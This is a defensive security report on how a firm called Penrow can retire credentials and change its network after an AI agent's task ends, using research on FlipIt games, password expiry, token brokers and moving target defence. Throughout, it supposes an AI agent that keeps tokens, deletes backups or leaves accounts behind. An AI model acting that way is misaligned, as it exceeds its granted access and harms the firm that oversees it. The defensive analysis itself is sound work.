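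A quiet year could lead Penrow to change its configurations less often, which would be a mistake. Frequent changes make the attacker give up, the defender then sees less need for them and slows down, and the attacker returns. Laszka and colleagues find conditions under which the two sides never settle, which is a good reason to commit to a timetable even when nothing seems to be happening.

### Prices for keys and passwords

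*Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, gives rough dollar figures for the game. In one example, a firm has 10,000 keys that protect its employees' documents. An attack that steals all of them costs $10,000, and each stolen key earns the attacker $4 a year, so the attacker needs to hold the keys for three months to recover the cost.

If the attacker can see the changes, the firm deters it by replacing the keys at least every three months. At $1 per replacement, this costs $4 per key per year, while a stolen key would cost the firm $200 a year. If the attacker can't see the changes, replacing the keys every six months is enough, which halves the replacement cost.

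The table applies the same calculation to cheaper attacks. Only the top row uses the price that Bowers's team chose.

| Cost of an attack | Longest interval that deters an attacker who sees changes | Firm's yearly cost per key |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3 months | $4 |
| $1,000 | 9 days | $40 |
| $100 | 22 hours | $400 |

If AI cut the cost of an attack to $100, deterrence would cost twice as much as the loss it prevented (bottom row). The firm could instead make attacks riskier. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of detecting the theft of any one key, and detection makes everything the attacker stole worthless. An attacker who takes all 10,000 keys then expects to earn 63% less, so in the original example the firm needs to replace its keys only every 248 days.

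Bowers and colleagues call a fixed 90-day password reset a poor strategy because an attacker can learn the timetable and steal each new password soon after the change. In their example, a reset costs the firm $17, control of an email account is worth $2 a day, and a stolen password costs the attacker between $4 and $30. They calculate the best average interval between resets made at random times, where knowing when the last reset happened doesn't help predict the next.

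| Attacker's cost per password | Best average interval | Attacker's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 15 days | Give up |
| $20 | 10 days | Give up |
| $18 | 66 days | Steal it every 42 days |
| $4 | 289 days | Steal it every 35 days |

As the attacker's cost falls from $30 to $20, the firm should reset passwords more often. But when the cost falls further, from $20 to $18, the best interval between resets jumps from 10 days to 66, because the firm stops trying to deter the attacker. Nobody knows an attacker's costs to within 10%, and an AI's are the hardest to know, so it would be a mistake to use a model like this to set an exact schedule.

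### Leaks that build up

In FlipIt, a move gives a player complete control. An AI working in Penrow's systems is more likely to learn things bit by bit, and replacing a token doesn't remove the network map from its notes.

*FlipLeakage* models this kind of leak. The attacker starts collecting information right after each change and benefits as it collects. Once it has enough to take over completely, it gets a one-off reward. A change can't undo past leaks and removes only part of the attacker's foothold. The share the attacker keeps is random, with every value from none to all equally likely.

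In one of the examples, an attacker needs an average of 3.3 weeks to take over, if the model's time unit is a week. The best interval between changes is about six days if each change is as bad for the defender as losing 1.4 days of control, and about ten days if it is as bad as losing 2.8. If it is as bad as losing 4.9 days, the defender does best to give up. Farhang and Grossklags also find that the defender should make changes more often against faster attackers, until attackers become so fast that defending is no longer worthwhile. FlipIt has the same turning point, even though *FlipLeakage* has a different kind of leak and changes that only partly work.

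### When one moment is enough

FlipIt rewards players for the time they spend in control. Van Dijk's team say that the game fits attackers who want lasting control, "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission". But an AI that wanted to delete Penrow's backups might need a working token for only a minute.

Zheng and colleagues allow for this with a version of the loss that counts any break-in between two changes in full, however short. Suppose an attacker always needs two days to learn a new token. If Penrow changes the token every three days, the attacker has control for a third of the time. That may be tolerable if the harm depends on how long the attacker has control, but if a moment is enough to do all the harm, Penrow suffers the full loss in every interval. If Penrow changes the token every day, the attacker never gets in.

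Frequent changes don't provide even this benefit if relearning takes no minimum time. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each day of finding the current token and misusing it at once, however new the token is. The chance of at least one misuse in a year is then 97%, whether Penrow changes the token every day or never.

A large one-off reward also makes deterrence much harder. In *FlipLeakage*, the attacker keeps playing if the reward, multiplied by the chance of taking over before the next change, is worth more than the resources an attempt uses. Suppose the reward is worth 1,000 days of control, taking over needs 30 days on average, and an attempt uses resources worth 10 days of control. Penrow would have to make changes about every seven hours to deter the attacker. If AI reduced the resources needed to the value of one day of control, Penrow would have to make changes every 43 minutes.

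These calculations also assume a rational attacker who weighs costs against benefits. A thief who buys stolen passwords probably does. But an AI agent may read the new token in a settings file as part of its job, on computing time that Penrow pays for. Its cost is then close to zero, and no interval is short enough to deter it. Nobody can be sure that an AI weighs costs this way if its aims can't be verified.

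*BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds an insider whose motives the defender doesn't know. The defender's moves win control back from the outside attacker, but the insider can still take a share of what the defender controls. An AI agent that keeps its access is in much the same position as the insider.

Some of FlipIt's conclusions hold even if the attacker isn't rational. If an attacker moves at a fixed rate regardless of the effort involved, and can't see Penrow's changes, its share of the time is still α₁/(2α₀) as long as Penrow moves at least as often. Doubling Penrow's rate therefore halves that share. Making changes easier and relearning slower also still helps. The thresholds at which an attacker gives up are much less reliable for an AI, and Penrow shouldn't count on them.

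### Exposure first, then a timetable

If a single moment is enough for an attack to succeed, the change has to come before the first attempt. Penrow is most likely to manage that by ending the agent's access and replacing the tokens as soon as the task is over. It can decide to do this without knowing the attacker's costs, or whether the attacker has any.

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards institute, take a similar approach to passwords. They forbid services from making users change passwords periodically, but require a change if there is evidence of compromise. The rule covers passwords that people choose or receive for logging in, so it isn't an argument against changing machine tokens on a schedule. Treating everything an AI could read as compromised is stricter than NIST's wording requires.

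Penrow still needs a timetable as a backup, because its register will miss some exposures. Suppose it misses one in ten. The tokens it catches work for three days after exposure, and the ones it misses work for a year. An exposed token then works for 39 days on average, which is hardly better than the 45 days Penrow would get from a 90-day timetable alone. If Penrow uses both, the average falls to about seven days.

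Penrow can't find the best timetable by trial and error. Zheng and colleagues have a method for learning the right interval from past break-ins, but it needs many of them. Their example is Facebook, which had about 600,000 compromised logins a day. A company trying to prevent a single disastrous misuse will never have that much data. It can still give the shortest intervals to the tokens that could do the most damage in one use, and change them as often as it can without causing outages.

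## Replacing passwords, keys and access tokens

Penrow's AI agent has finished its task, and the company has 60 exposed tokens to replace. It should first end the agent's access. It can then replace each token in six steps:

1. Find every system that uses the old credential.
2. Create the replacement where the AI can't read it.
3. Switch each system over to the replacement.
4. Revoke the old credential.
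5. End any sessions that someone opened with it.
6. Look for accounts, keys and other credentials that someone created with it.

### Why the order matters

If Penrow revokes a token before finding every program that uses it, some of those programs will stop working. Staff who need to get parcels moving again may then turn the old token back on. The exposure register won't prevent this, because it lists where the AI could read a token, and the programs that use the token may be elsewhere.

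Penrow needs an inventory for this. In its *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020), NIST tells organisations to include one in their plans for recovering from a compromised key. In a draft revision (Barker and Barker, 2025), NIST says the inventory should record who owns or shares each key, what it is for and when it expires, but normally not the key itself. An inventory that held the keys would expose all of them to any agent that could read it.

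If Penrow has no inventory, it can check each service's login records to see which programs have used the token. A month of records will miss a program that runs once a year. Mistakes at this stage can let intruders in, as happened at Cloudflare and the software project Trivy after staff replaced credentials incompletely.

Staff can draw up the inventory while the agent is still working, but should create the new tokens only after its access ends. NIST advises keeping unencrypted keys in protected devices and preventing people from viewing them, and the same precaution makes sense for an AI. Staff therefore shouldn't ask an agent to replace tokens by printing new ones and pasting them into files, because it would learn every one.

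The system that Penrow's agent rebuilt installs software on all 200 machines, so staff would naturally use it to deliver the new tokens. If the agent's code copies settings into a log, whether by accident or design, the new tokens will end up there too. Penrow should deliver them by another route, or have someone check that part of the code first. It also shouldn't send a new key encrypted with the old one, because anyone who has the old key and intercepts the message can read the new key.

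During the switch, the old and new tokens usually both have to work for a while. This overlap prevents an outage but extends the old token's residual life. At the earlier rate of 1% a day, there is a 7% chance that someone will try to misuse the old token during a one-week overlap. If there are signs that someone is misusing the old token, Penrow should revoke it immediately and accept the outage.

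To revoke a token, staff have to disable it at the service that issued it. If they only delete it from a settings file, the service will still accept it from anyone who kept a copy.

A session secret may keep working after the password changes. Many services issue this temporary credential at login so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every request. An agent's session secret can end up in its transcript or files, just as a password can. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* recommend that services make users log in again at least every 30 days at the lowest of three security levels, every 24 hours at the middle level and every 12 hours at the highest. If Penrow changed a password but left a 30-day session open, there would be a 26% chance of an attempted misuse before the session expired, at the same rate of 1% a day.

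Staff have to revoke old credentials before ending sessions, because otherwise anyone with an old credential can log in again. The search for new accounts comes last, because anyone who still has access can create another account after the search.

An agent might create such an account during an ordinary task without any bad intent, for example by setting up a service account to test its work and leaving it in place. If staff find one, they have to take it through the same six steps. If the account could read the place where Penrow stores its new tokens, those tokens are exposed too, and staff have to replace them again. A quick search for powerful accounts before step 2 could prevent this repeated work.

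### Guessing the new password from the old one

Replacing a credential achieves little if someone who knows the old value can work out the new one. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) measured how often this is possible with passwords people choose, using records from the University of North Carolina, where users had to change their passwords every three months.

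The university gave the researchers 51,141 password hashes from 10,374 closed accounts. A hash is a scrambled version of a password that a service stores to check logins. Nobody can unscramble it directly, but anyone who has it can test guesses against it. The researchers cracked 31,075 of the passwords and kept the 7,752 accounts in which they knew at least one password that the user had later replaced. For each account, they picked one of these known passwords at random and tried to find a randomly chosen later one, which could be several changes away.

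The program searched for the new password by making small edits to the old one. It used 534 edits, such as replacing one digit with another, capitalising a letter, repeating a symbol, or moving a block of characters from one end to the other. A single edit turns "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". The program tried up to three edits in a row, which allows about 153 million sequences.

The program used four-fifths of the accounts to learn an efficient order for trying these sequences. The sequence that found the most new passwords came first, then the one that found the most of the remaining passwords, and so on. The researchers then tested this order on the other fifth of the accounts. Most sequences don't apply to a given password (one that changes a 7 can't be used on a password without a 7), so the program needed only about 8,400 guesses, on average, for each password it found.

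In an offline attack, the attacker can test as many guesses as they like, for example against a stolen encrypted file. The program found the later password in 41% of accounts under these conditions, taking less than three seconds per password on an ordinary processor of the time.

An online attacker has to try each guess on a live login page, which may lock the account after a few failures. Using only the 50 most successful edits, one at a time, the program broke into 17% of accounts. It needed fewer than five guesses on average for those accounts, but some took more, so a strict limit of five would have reduced the share to 13%.

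The 41% figure may be somewhat high for passwords in general, because the study left out 2,622 accounts, mostly ones for which the researchers had cracked no passwords. But even if the search had failed on all of them, it would have succeeded on 31% of the total.

Starting with a strong password gave little protection. When Zhang and colleagues sorted accounts by estimated password strength, the offline search succeeded on 54% of the weakest fifth, 22% of the next fifth and 40% of the strongest fifth. They suggest that people who have put effort into a good password may be reluctant to create an entirely new one, though they didn't test this.

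Past habits were a much better guide. If a user had made edits of this kind before, the offline search succeeded 63% of the time, and the online search succeeded 39% of the time in about four guesses on average. An AI agent that can read old versions of a settings file may see several past passwords in a row and learn the user's habit from them. If an agent has read "Depot2025!", changing the password to "Depot2026!" gives little protection.

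### Tokens, host names and derived keys

Searching by edits doesn't work on a token that a computer generated at random, because the new token is unrelated to the old one. A token with 128 random bits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and knowing last month's token rules out only one of them. But some machine credentials aren't random. If Penrow's tokens consisted of a fixed company prefix, a machine name and the month, an agent that had read a few of them could work out next month's.

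Host names have the same weakness. If staff replace a server called backup-03 with one called backup-04, anyone who knew the old name will try the new one first. A random name avoids this, but it doesn't help if the agent can still look names up in the company's directory.

The relationship between keys is harder to spot when a program makes each new key by putting the old one through a fixed formula, so that K₁ produces K₂, K₂ produces K₃, and so on. The keys look random and unrelated, but anyone who has K₁ and the formula can calculate all the later ones. NIST calls this key update and forbids it in US federal applications. After an exposure, a firm needs what NIST calls re-keying, which is making a new key that is entirely independent of the old one. Penrow's agent could read the deployment source code, so Penrow has to assume the agent has any formula in it.

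Many systems instead derive keys from one master key. A program might combine the master key with each machine's name to produce a separate key for that machine. If the formula is hard to reverse, as NIST requires, an agent that has read one machine's key can't work out the master key or any other machine's key. Penrow could then safely derive a replacement from the same master key and some new input. But an agent that has read the master key can calculate the replacements too, so Penrow has to replace the master key before deriving new keys.

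Certificates can mislead staff in a similar way. A web certificate links a site's name to a public key, and the site proves its identity with the matching private key. A firm can renew a certificate with a new expiry date but keep the same pair of keys. Anyone who has copied the private key can then use it with the new certificate.

Replacing an encryption key has a further limit, because someone who has the old key and a copy of a file can still read that copy. When Penrow revokes a token, the service starts refusing it, but no service can stop the old key from decrypting a copied file. The new key protects only what Penrow encrypts from then on, and any older files that it re-encrypts before someone copies them.

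### Whether to replace credentials on a schedule

The standards seem to contradict each other on scheduled replacement. NIST forbids services from making people change their passwords periodically, but it recommends limiting how long keys are used. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), an industry group that sets the rules for web certificates, has decided to cut the certificates' maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47.

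The 2025 edition of NIST's guidelines forbids services from requiring periodic password changes, which the previous edition only advised against. This is largely because people choose weaker passwords when they expect to change them soon, and often make a small, predictable change to the old one, as NIST explained in its answers to common questions about the previous edition.

Scheduled password changes offer little protection against guessing, even when people choose each new password well. Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015) calculated a limit on the benefit in *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies*. Suppose there are N equally likely passwords and an attacker has time for N guesses. If the password never changes, the attacker is certain to find it by trying them all.

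Suppose the user changes the password at regular intervals, dividing the attack into n equal periods. In each period the attacker can try N/n passwords, so the attacker's chance of failing is 1 − 1/n. The chance of failing in every period is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. For four periods this is 32%, and as n grows it approaches 1/e, or about 37%. However often the user changes the password, the attacker succeeds at least 63% of the time.

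Expiry helps most in that case. If the attacker has time to try only a tenth of the possible passwords, the chance of success is 10% without password changes and at least 9.5% with them. An attacker who has time for many more than N guesses will probably succeed either way.

People choose some passwords more often than others, which can make scheduled changes harmful. Suppose 1% of people use the most common password and the top four together cover 2%. An attacker with four guesses against a fixed password has a 2% chance of success. If the user instead changes the password after each guess, choosing as other people do, the attacker can try the most common password every time and has a 3.9% chance.

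None of this applies to a password the attacker already has, because nobody needs to guess it. If an AI has read a password, replacing it with an independent one makes the old one useless. NIST's rule for passwords still requires a change after a compromise, so it doesn't justify leaving an exposed credential in place.

Replacing keys on a schedule mainly defends against unnoticed theft. NIST suggests a limit of one or two years for most keys used to log in or grant access, and about one year for master keys. In the 2025 draft, NIST says the main reason to choose one year over two is that someone is more likely to gain unauthorised access to a key over the longer period.

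NIST calls these periods rough guidelines and doesn't say that shorter is always better. It warns that where people distribute keys by hand, changing them more often may increase the risk of exposure, and that fewer, more careful replacements may be safer. The argument for frequent replacement therefore depends on doing it reliably, which usually means automating it.

Web certificate lifetimes are becoming much shorter. The first reduction took effect on 15 March 2026, according to Richard Hicks' *47-Day TLS Certificates*. Each new limit applies only to certificates issued on or after its start date, so one issued on 14 March 2026 could last until April 2027. The table shows what the limits mean for a private key exposed at a random moment, if the site replaces the certificate and key only when the certificate expires. The last column again assumes attempts at a rate of 1% a day.

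| Certificates issued from | Longest lifetime | Average residual life | Chance of an attempt before replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days | 75% |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days | 57% |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days | 37% |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 24 days | 20% |

The reduction to 47 days is a big improvement when nobody notices an exposure, but 24 days is still a long time to keep using a key that is known to be exposed.

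The three policies are consistent because they cover different kinds of secret. People who have to invent a new password every few months often choose predictable ones, while software can generate an independent key every time. Frequent replacement therefore makes sense for Penrow's tokens, provided that software creates and installs them, but much less sense for the passwords its drivers type in.

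### Credentials that expire with the task

It would be better if the agent never had a lasting credential. One way to ensure this is to give it tokens that expire when its task ends.

NIST already recommends that some keys used to set up encrypted connections last for only a single exchange. For an agent, a separate program could issue a token that works for an hour and replace it every hour until the task ends. If attempted misuse occurs at a rate of 1% a day and the last token has a full hour left when the task ends, the chance of an attempt before it expires is about 1 in 2,400, compared with about 1 in 34 for a token with three days left.

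Requesting each new token requires a separate credential. If the agent holds that credential, it can keep getting new tokens after the task ends. Penrow should instead give the credential to the program that starts and stops the agent, and keep it where the agent can't read it.

Some services check a short-lived token by looking at its expiry date and digital signature, without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the issuer may have no way to cancel a token early. The lifetime therefore has to be short enough that Penrow could accept a leaked token working until it expires. The signing key also becomes very valuable, because anyone who has it can make as many tokens as they like.

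Expiry doesn't prevent misuse during the task or remove what the agent created. If the agent used a one-hour token to set up a permanent account, the account will still exist after the token expires. Penrow can skip the first four steps of the replacement procedure for these tokens, but it still has to end sessions and look for new accounts.

### Credentials the AI never sees

Penrow can also put a separate service, often called a broker, between the agent and the systems it uses. The agent sends the broker a request without a credential, such as a request to restart a program on a particular machine. The broker checks whether the agent may do this, adds the credential and passes the request on. It then returns the result without the credential. The credential never appears in the transcript, so a later model trained on the transcript can't learn it from there.

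The broker has to know which agent is asking. If the agent identifies itself with an ordinary password, that password is exposed like any other. A better option is a private key held in hardware that can use the key without releasing it. The highest of NIST's three security levels requires keys that nobody can export. NIST wrote that rule for people logging in, but it suits AI agents well, because an agent can't copy such a key into its notes and can use it only while it has access to the hardware.

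Staff still need records of what happens at the broker. In its 2025 draft, NIST says that organisations should be able to trace any access to an unencrypted key to whoever or whatever accessed it, including a device, application or process, which covers an AI agent. If Penrow finds that a key has leaked, these records will help staff work out who could have taken it and what else it protected.

Using a broker limits what the agent learns but doesn't by itself limit what it can do. An agent allowed to delete files through the broker can delete the wrong ones without ever seeing a token, so the broker's rules need to be narrow. The broker is also a tempting target because it holds many credentials in one place, and work stops if it fails. Hiding a token behind a broker is pointless if the agent can still read the same token in a settings file.

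Short-lived tokens are probably easier to introduce where services already support them, because the agent can connect to each service directly. A broker is more useful for an old service that accepts only a fixed token, and for credentials that could do serious harm in a few minutes. Penrow can combine the two by having the broker use short-lived tokens, so that any token leaked from the broker soon expires. The case for both designs is based on how they work, since neither NIST document reports trials with AI agents.

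### Penrow's 60 tokens

Of the 60 tokens, 12 give access to the customer database, three give access to the backups, and one can be used to publish updates to the parcel scanners. Suppose these 16 tokens are all different, and the other 44 let the installation system log in to machines and services. Five of those 44 belong to old programs that accept only fixed tokens.

Penrow should start with the 16 that open the database, reach the backups or publish updates, and aim to replace them all on the day the agent's access ends. It can then replace the other 44 in batches over the next two days, checking after each batch that software still installs correctly. A program should generate every new token at random.

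Before the next agent starts, Penrow can arrange things so that there is much less to replace.

| Tokens | What the next agent gets | Work left when its task ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for scanner updates | Use through a broker, with staff approving each update | Review the updates it published |
| 12 for the customer database | Nothing, as the task doesn't need them | None |
| 3 for the backups | Nothing, as the task doesn't need them | None |
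| 39 for installing software | Tokens that last one hour | End sessions and look for new accounts |
| 5 for old programs | Fixed tokens | All six steps |

The easiest improvement is to move the 15 tokens in the second and third rows out of the settings files the agent could read, which requires no new technology. The agent was rebuilding an installation system and had no reason to read customer records or backups. It could read those tokens only because somebody had put them in the same files as the ones it needed.

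If staff replace each token properly 95% of the time, as assumed earlier, they have only a 5% chance of replacing all 60 properly. With five tokens left to replace, that chance rises to 77%. Penrow could also move those five behind the broker, which would leave no fixed tokens for the next agent to read.

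## Changing network layout and software configuration

After Penrow replaces all 60 tokens, the agent's notes will still contain an accurate map of the company's 200 machines. If nobody changes the network, that map will stay useful for another 18 months on average.

Moving target defence could shorten the useful life of what an AI has learned by repeatedly changing addresses, network layout or software variants. Researchers developed it against outsiders, who have to explore a network before they can attack it. Many of their results are discouraging even against outsiders, and an AI that already works inside the network is harder to defend against.

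### What changes, when and how

Sengupta and colleagues describe a moving target defence in terms of three choices: which configurations the system can switch between, when it switches, and how it picks the next one.

For network addresses, the set contains every way of assigning the available addresses to the machines, and it has to be large. If Penrow's 200 machines share a block of 256 addresses, a random guess will hit a machine 78% of the time, however often their addresses change. A defence can also switch between different programs that do the same job. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) calls this diversity, and distinguishes it from shuffling, which includes changing addresses.

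The changes can come at fixed or random intervals, after an event such as a security alert, or both. Penrow would count the end of each AI task as such an event.

The procedure also has to be unpredictable. In Qian and colleagues' simulation of moving intrusion detectors, an attacker that knew all the detectors' future positions always reached the target, however far away it started. An attacker that could see only their current positions did worse the further it had to go.

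### Shuffling network addresses

Shuffling addresses would be pointless if staff and programs couldn't find the machines afterwards, so these systems need a lookup service. Green, MacFarland and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Network-Based Moving Target Defenses*, describe one that works roughly like this:

1. A program asks the lookup service where to find the customer database.
2. The service picks a random address and gives it to the program, with an expiry time of five seconds or less.
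3. If the program connects in time, a translating device passes its traffic to the real machine.
4. The device remembers the connection, so the program can keep using it after the address expires.

A single network using IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, typically has 2⁶⁴ addresses to choose from. An attacker trying a billion a second would need more than 500 years to try them all. Networks that use the older addresses have far fewer, so they also need a way to detect and block scanning.

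Green's team say that new addresses must stay unpredictable even to a client whose permission has expired or been revoked. Penrow's agent is such a client once its task is over. In MT6D, one of the systems they reviewed, two machines calculate their own changing addresses from a shared key, a hardware identifier and the time. An agent that had read the key and the identifiers could calculate the addresses too, so Penrow would have to replace the key before changing addresses could keep the agent out.

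### Shuffling a program's memory

The most successful moving target defence is memory-layout randomisation, which works inside a single computer. Some attacks take over a running program by making it jump to a particular place in its memory, so the attacker has to know where the program's code and data are. Randomisation puts them somewhere different each time the program starts. All the major operating systems use it.

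*On the Challenges of Effective Movement* (Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues, 2014) reports that 64-bit Linux at the time placed shared libraries, which hold code that many programs use, at one of 2²⁸ (about 268 million) positions. Linux placed the heap, where a program keeps much of its working data, at one of only 2¹³ (8,192). The libraries also moved as a single block, so an attacker who found one could work out where all the others were.

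Developers can also vary software by inserting do-nothing instructions at random points when they build a program, a method Hobson's team discuss. A program with 1,000 instructions then has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible variants that all do the same job. Penrow could rebuild its deployment software this way after each AI task. Someone who had read the source code would still understand the program's logic, including any mistakes in it, but wouldn't know the layout of the copy Penrow was running.

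### Five kinds of attack

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) examines how much an organisation gains by changing a random setting repeatedly instead of choosing it once. The paper studies defences inside software, such as memory-layout randomisation, and finds that the gain depends on how the attacker deals with the setting.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker does | Benefit of repeated changes |
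|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Uses a weakness that doesn't depend on the setting | None |
| Deputy | Gets a program that knows the setting to do the work | None |
| Brute force and entropy reduction | Guesses the setting, or finds an attack that works for many settings at once | At most doubles the expected time |
| Probing | Learns the setting from a reply, then attacks | Some, if changes are very fast |
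| Incremental | Learns the setting one piece at a time | Possibly large |

Attackers can often get around a defence because it leaves something in place. An early Apple version of memory randomisation moved the libraries but not the program's own code, so attackers could still use that code. If a website passes visitors' text straight to its database as commands, rearranging its memory won't stop attackers from exploiting that flaw.

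Deputy attacks (second row) are probably the most important for Penrow. Its deployment system needs the current addresses of all 200 machines. If an agent can use that system to install something on the backup server, it doesn't need the server's address, so changing the address would make no difference, even if Penrow did it every minute.

In a probing attack, a single reply may reveal the whole setting. Evans's team point out that software can then construct the attack automatically, so the defender may have only about two network round trips to change the setting. An AI can similarly learn an address by reading a settings file, without sending an unusual request.

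### Guessing

Suppose a program's library could be at any of 65,536 positions, and an attacker finds out after each guess whether it was right.

If the position never changes, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess. The right position is equally likely to be anywhere in the attacker's list of 65,536, so finding it takes (65,536 + 1)/2 guesses on average, or about 32,768.

At most, the defender can choose a new position after every guess. Ruling out wrong guesses then doesn't help the attacker, and each guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right. The attacker needs 65,536 guesses on average, only twice as many as when the position stays fixed.

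Evans and colleagues cite an attack that took 216 seconds on average against a web server with 65,536 possible positions. Constant changes would have raised the average to about seven minutes. Doubling the number of positions to 131,072 and never changing them would have had the same effect, so adding positions is usually a better use of effort than changing them more often.

Entropy reduction makes guessing easier. If a guess can land anywhere in a range of 128 positions and still work, the attacker has 512 ranges to try instead of 65,536 positions. Finding the right one takes about 256 guesses on average if the target's position stays fixed, and 512 if it changes constantly.

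### Learning one piece at a time

Repeated changes help much more when an attacker has to collect several pieces of information and a change makes all of them useless.

Evans's team model this with a secret key of *b* parts, each with *s* possible values. The attacker works on one part at a time and knows when a guess is right. Each guess, or probe, takes the same time. In their example, *b* is 4 and *s* is 256.

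If a key has four parts with 256 possible values each, an attacker guessing the whole key at once faces 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possibilities. Guessing one part at a time takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 probes if the key never changes, and about 514 on average.

Now suppose the defender changes the key after every *m* probes, and the attacker has to start again. To find the chance that the attacker finishes within one round, count the ways it could happen. The number of keys that take exactly *L* probes to find is

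N(L) = Σₜ (−1)ᵗ C(b, t) C(L − ts − 1, b − 1)

where *t* runs from 0 to *b*, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, which is zero if *n* is smaller than *k*. The terms with *t* above zero correct for the fact that no part can take more than *s* probes. If a round has no more than 256 probes, no correction is necessary. Adding up N(L) for every *L* up to *m* then gives C(m, 4).

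There is a simpler way to see this. Four of the *m* probes have to be the successful ones, and choosing which four they are also fixes how many wrong guesses came before each. Every key is equally likely, so the chance of success in one round is

P(m) = C(m, 4) / 256⁴

With a change every 100 probes, C(100, 4) is 3,921,225, and the attacker's chance of success in one round is 3,921,225/4,294,967,296, or about 0.09%. Over *j* rounds, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − P(m))ʲ. Ten rounds, or 1,000 probes, give the attacker a chance of about 0.9%.

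| Key changes after | Chance of success in 1,000 probes | Probes needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Almost certain | About 700 |
| 100 probes | 0.9% | 250,000 |
| 50 probes | 0.1% | 2.1 million |
| 25 probes | 0.01% | 20 million |
| 4 probes | 6 in 100 million | 40 billion |

Evans and colleagues call a change every 50 or 100 probes ineffective because the attacker's chance of success "quickly exceeds 90%". By their own formula, an attacker needs 250,000 probes to reach 90% with a change every 100 probes, over 300 times as many as with no changes. That is a large benefit, but an attacker who can send 1,000 probes a second still reaches 90% in about four minutes.

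Defenders usually make changes at timed intervals, which makes speed even more valuable to the attacker. Evans's team cite a system that could change keys every tenth of a second while slowing programs by 14% on average. An attacker sending 1,000 probes a second gets 100 in each round and needs about four minutes for a 90% chance of success. At 2,000 probes a second, it gets 200 in each round. Its chance per round rises from 0.09% to 1.5%, and it needs only 15 seconds. Doubling the attacker's speed cuts the time by a factor of about 17 because C(m, 4) grows roughly with the fourth power of *m*.

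Changing the key after suspicious events helps with this. Wrong guesses often crash the program, and a system called RISE chooses a new key after each crash. An attacker whose guesses cause crashes therefore can't build on earlier successes. Evans's team warns that a skilled attacker may find a probe that doesn't trigger a key change, and suggests also changing the key on a schedule.

Defenders can also combine two defences so that an attacker can't test them separately. Evans and colleagues give an example with 2²⁴ possible memory layouts and a key that an attacker could otherwise guess one byte at a time. The attacker has to guess the layout and a byte of the key together, with a 1 in 2³² chance of success. If the attacker could test each defence separately, the numbers of possibilities would add instead of multiplying.

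All of this assumes that the attacker has to learn the pieces one by one. An agent that finds the whole network map on the staff wiki learns in one step what it would otherwise need four searches to find, so Penrow wouldn't get the large benefit in the table.

### Coverage, unpredictability and timeliness

Hobson's team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory set three requirements for a moving target defence. They divided whatever an attacker might use into a static part *S* and a moving part *D*, and stated each requirement in terms of information.

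**Coverage** means moving everything that matters. The static part must reveal nothing about the moving part, written I(D; S) = 0, and must not be enough for an attack by itself. The share of the system that moves is a poor measure of coverage. A defence could protect 80% of a firm's data and still miss all the valuable data, if that makes up only 10% of the total. At Penrow, changing the addresses would fail this test if the wiki still listed the new ones.

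**Unpredictability** means having too many possible settings for an attacker to guess. The entropy H(D), which measures the attacker's uncertainty in bits, must therefore be large. Each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely settings. If staff numbered the machines in order after every move, an agent that found one address could work out the rest.

**Timeliness** means changing a setting after the attacker has observed it and before the attacker can use what it saw. If an attack takes time *T*, the attacker should not be able to infer anything about the setting at *t*₀ + *T* from what it saw up to time *t*₀. Formally, I(D at t₀ + T; D at τ) = 0 for every τ up to t₀, where D is the setting and I is mutual information. Weekly changes fail this test against an agent that needs two days to map the network and an hour to misuse the map.

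Hobson and colleagues call poor timeliness the greatest flaw in existing techniques. Designers often include a timer, but without a clear idea of what the attacker does and when, they can't tell whether the changes come at useful moments.

Evans's team describe an alternative that doesn't rely on secrecy. A firm runs two copies of a program with memory layouts that have no address in common, sends both the same input, and compares what they do. An attack that needs a particular address can work on at most one copy, so the two behave differently and the firm knows something is wrong. The method works even if the attacker has read both layouts, which makes it attractive against an AI that may have seen everything. But it takes extra computing power, the copies have to stay closely synchronised, and it doesn't stop circumvention or deputy attacks.

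### Two network experiments

*Analysis of Concurrent Moving Target Defenses* (Connell, Pham and Philip, 2018) tested two defences on a web server in a laboratory. One moved the server to a random address in a block of about 256. The other switched at random among three web server programs, only one of which had the flaw the attacker used. Both made changes at random intervals, and the time since the last change didn't help predict the next.

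The attacker was a script that scanned the network, identified the web server program and used the flaw. This took 28 seconds on average. Connell's team ran 500 attacks at each setting, while a simulated customer kept trying to use the server.

| Average time between changes | Attacks that succeeded, changing addresses | Server available, changing addresses | Attacks that succeeded, changing programs | Server available, changing programs |
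|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 120 seconds | 78% | 92% | 21% | 99.7% |
| 60 seconds | 64% | 82% | 19% | 98.6% |
| 30 seconds | 40% | 74% | 15% | 98.1% |

Changing addresses every 30 seconds still let 40% of attacks through and made the server unavailable to customers about a quarter of the time. Each address change took 9.6 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for a program change. When Connell and colleagues weighed security against availability for a firm that needs its service to stay up, the best option they tested was to change programs every 30 seconds and keep the addresses fixed.

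Changing programs looks much better mostly because the flawed program ran only a third of the time. A firm that knew which program had the flaw would stop using it. The benefit also shrank when there were more machines to attack. With six servers that each changed programs every 30 seconds, the attacker got into at least one of them 84% of the time, and Penrow has 200 servers.

*MTD-Playground* (Farhad, Tahera and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from changing traffic routes. It simulated a small company network with a public web server, an internal application server, a database and a workstation, connected by four switches. An attacker had to get through the web and application servers to steal data from the database. The system changed routes every 10, 20 or 30 seconds.

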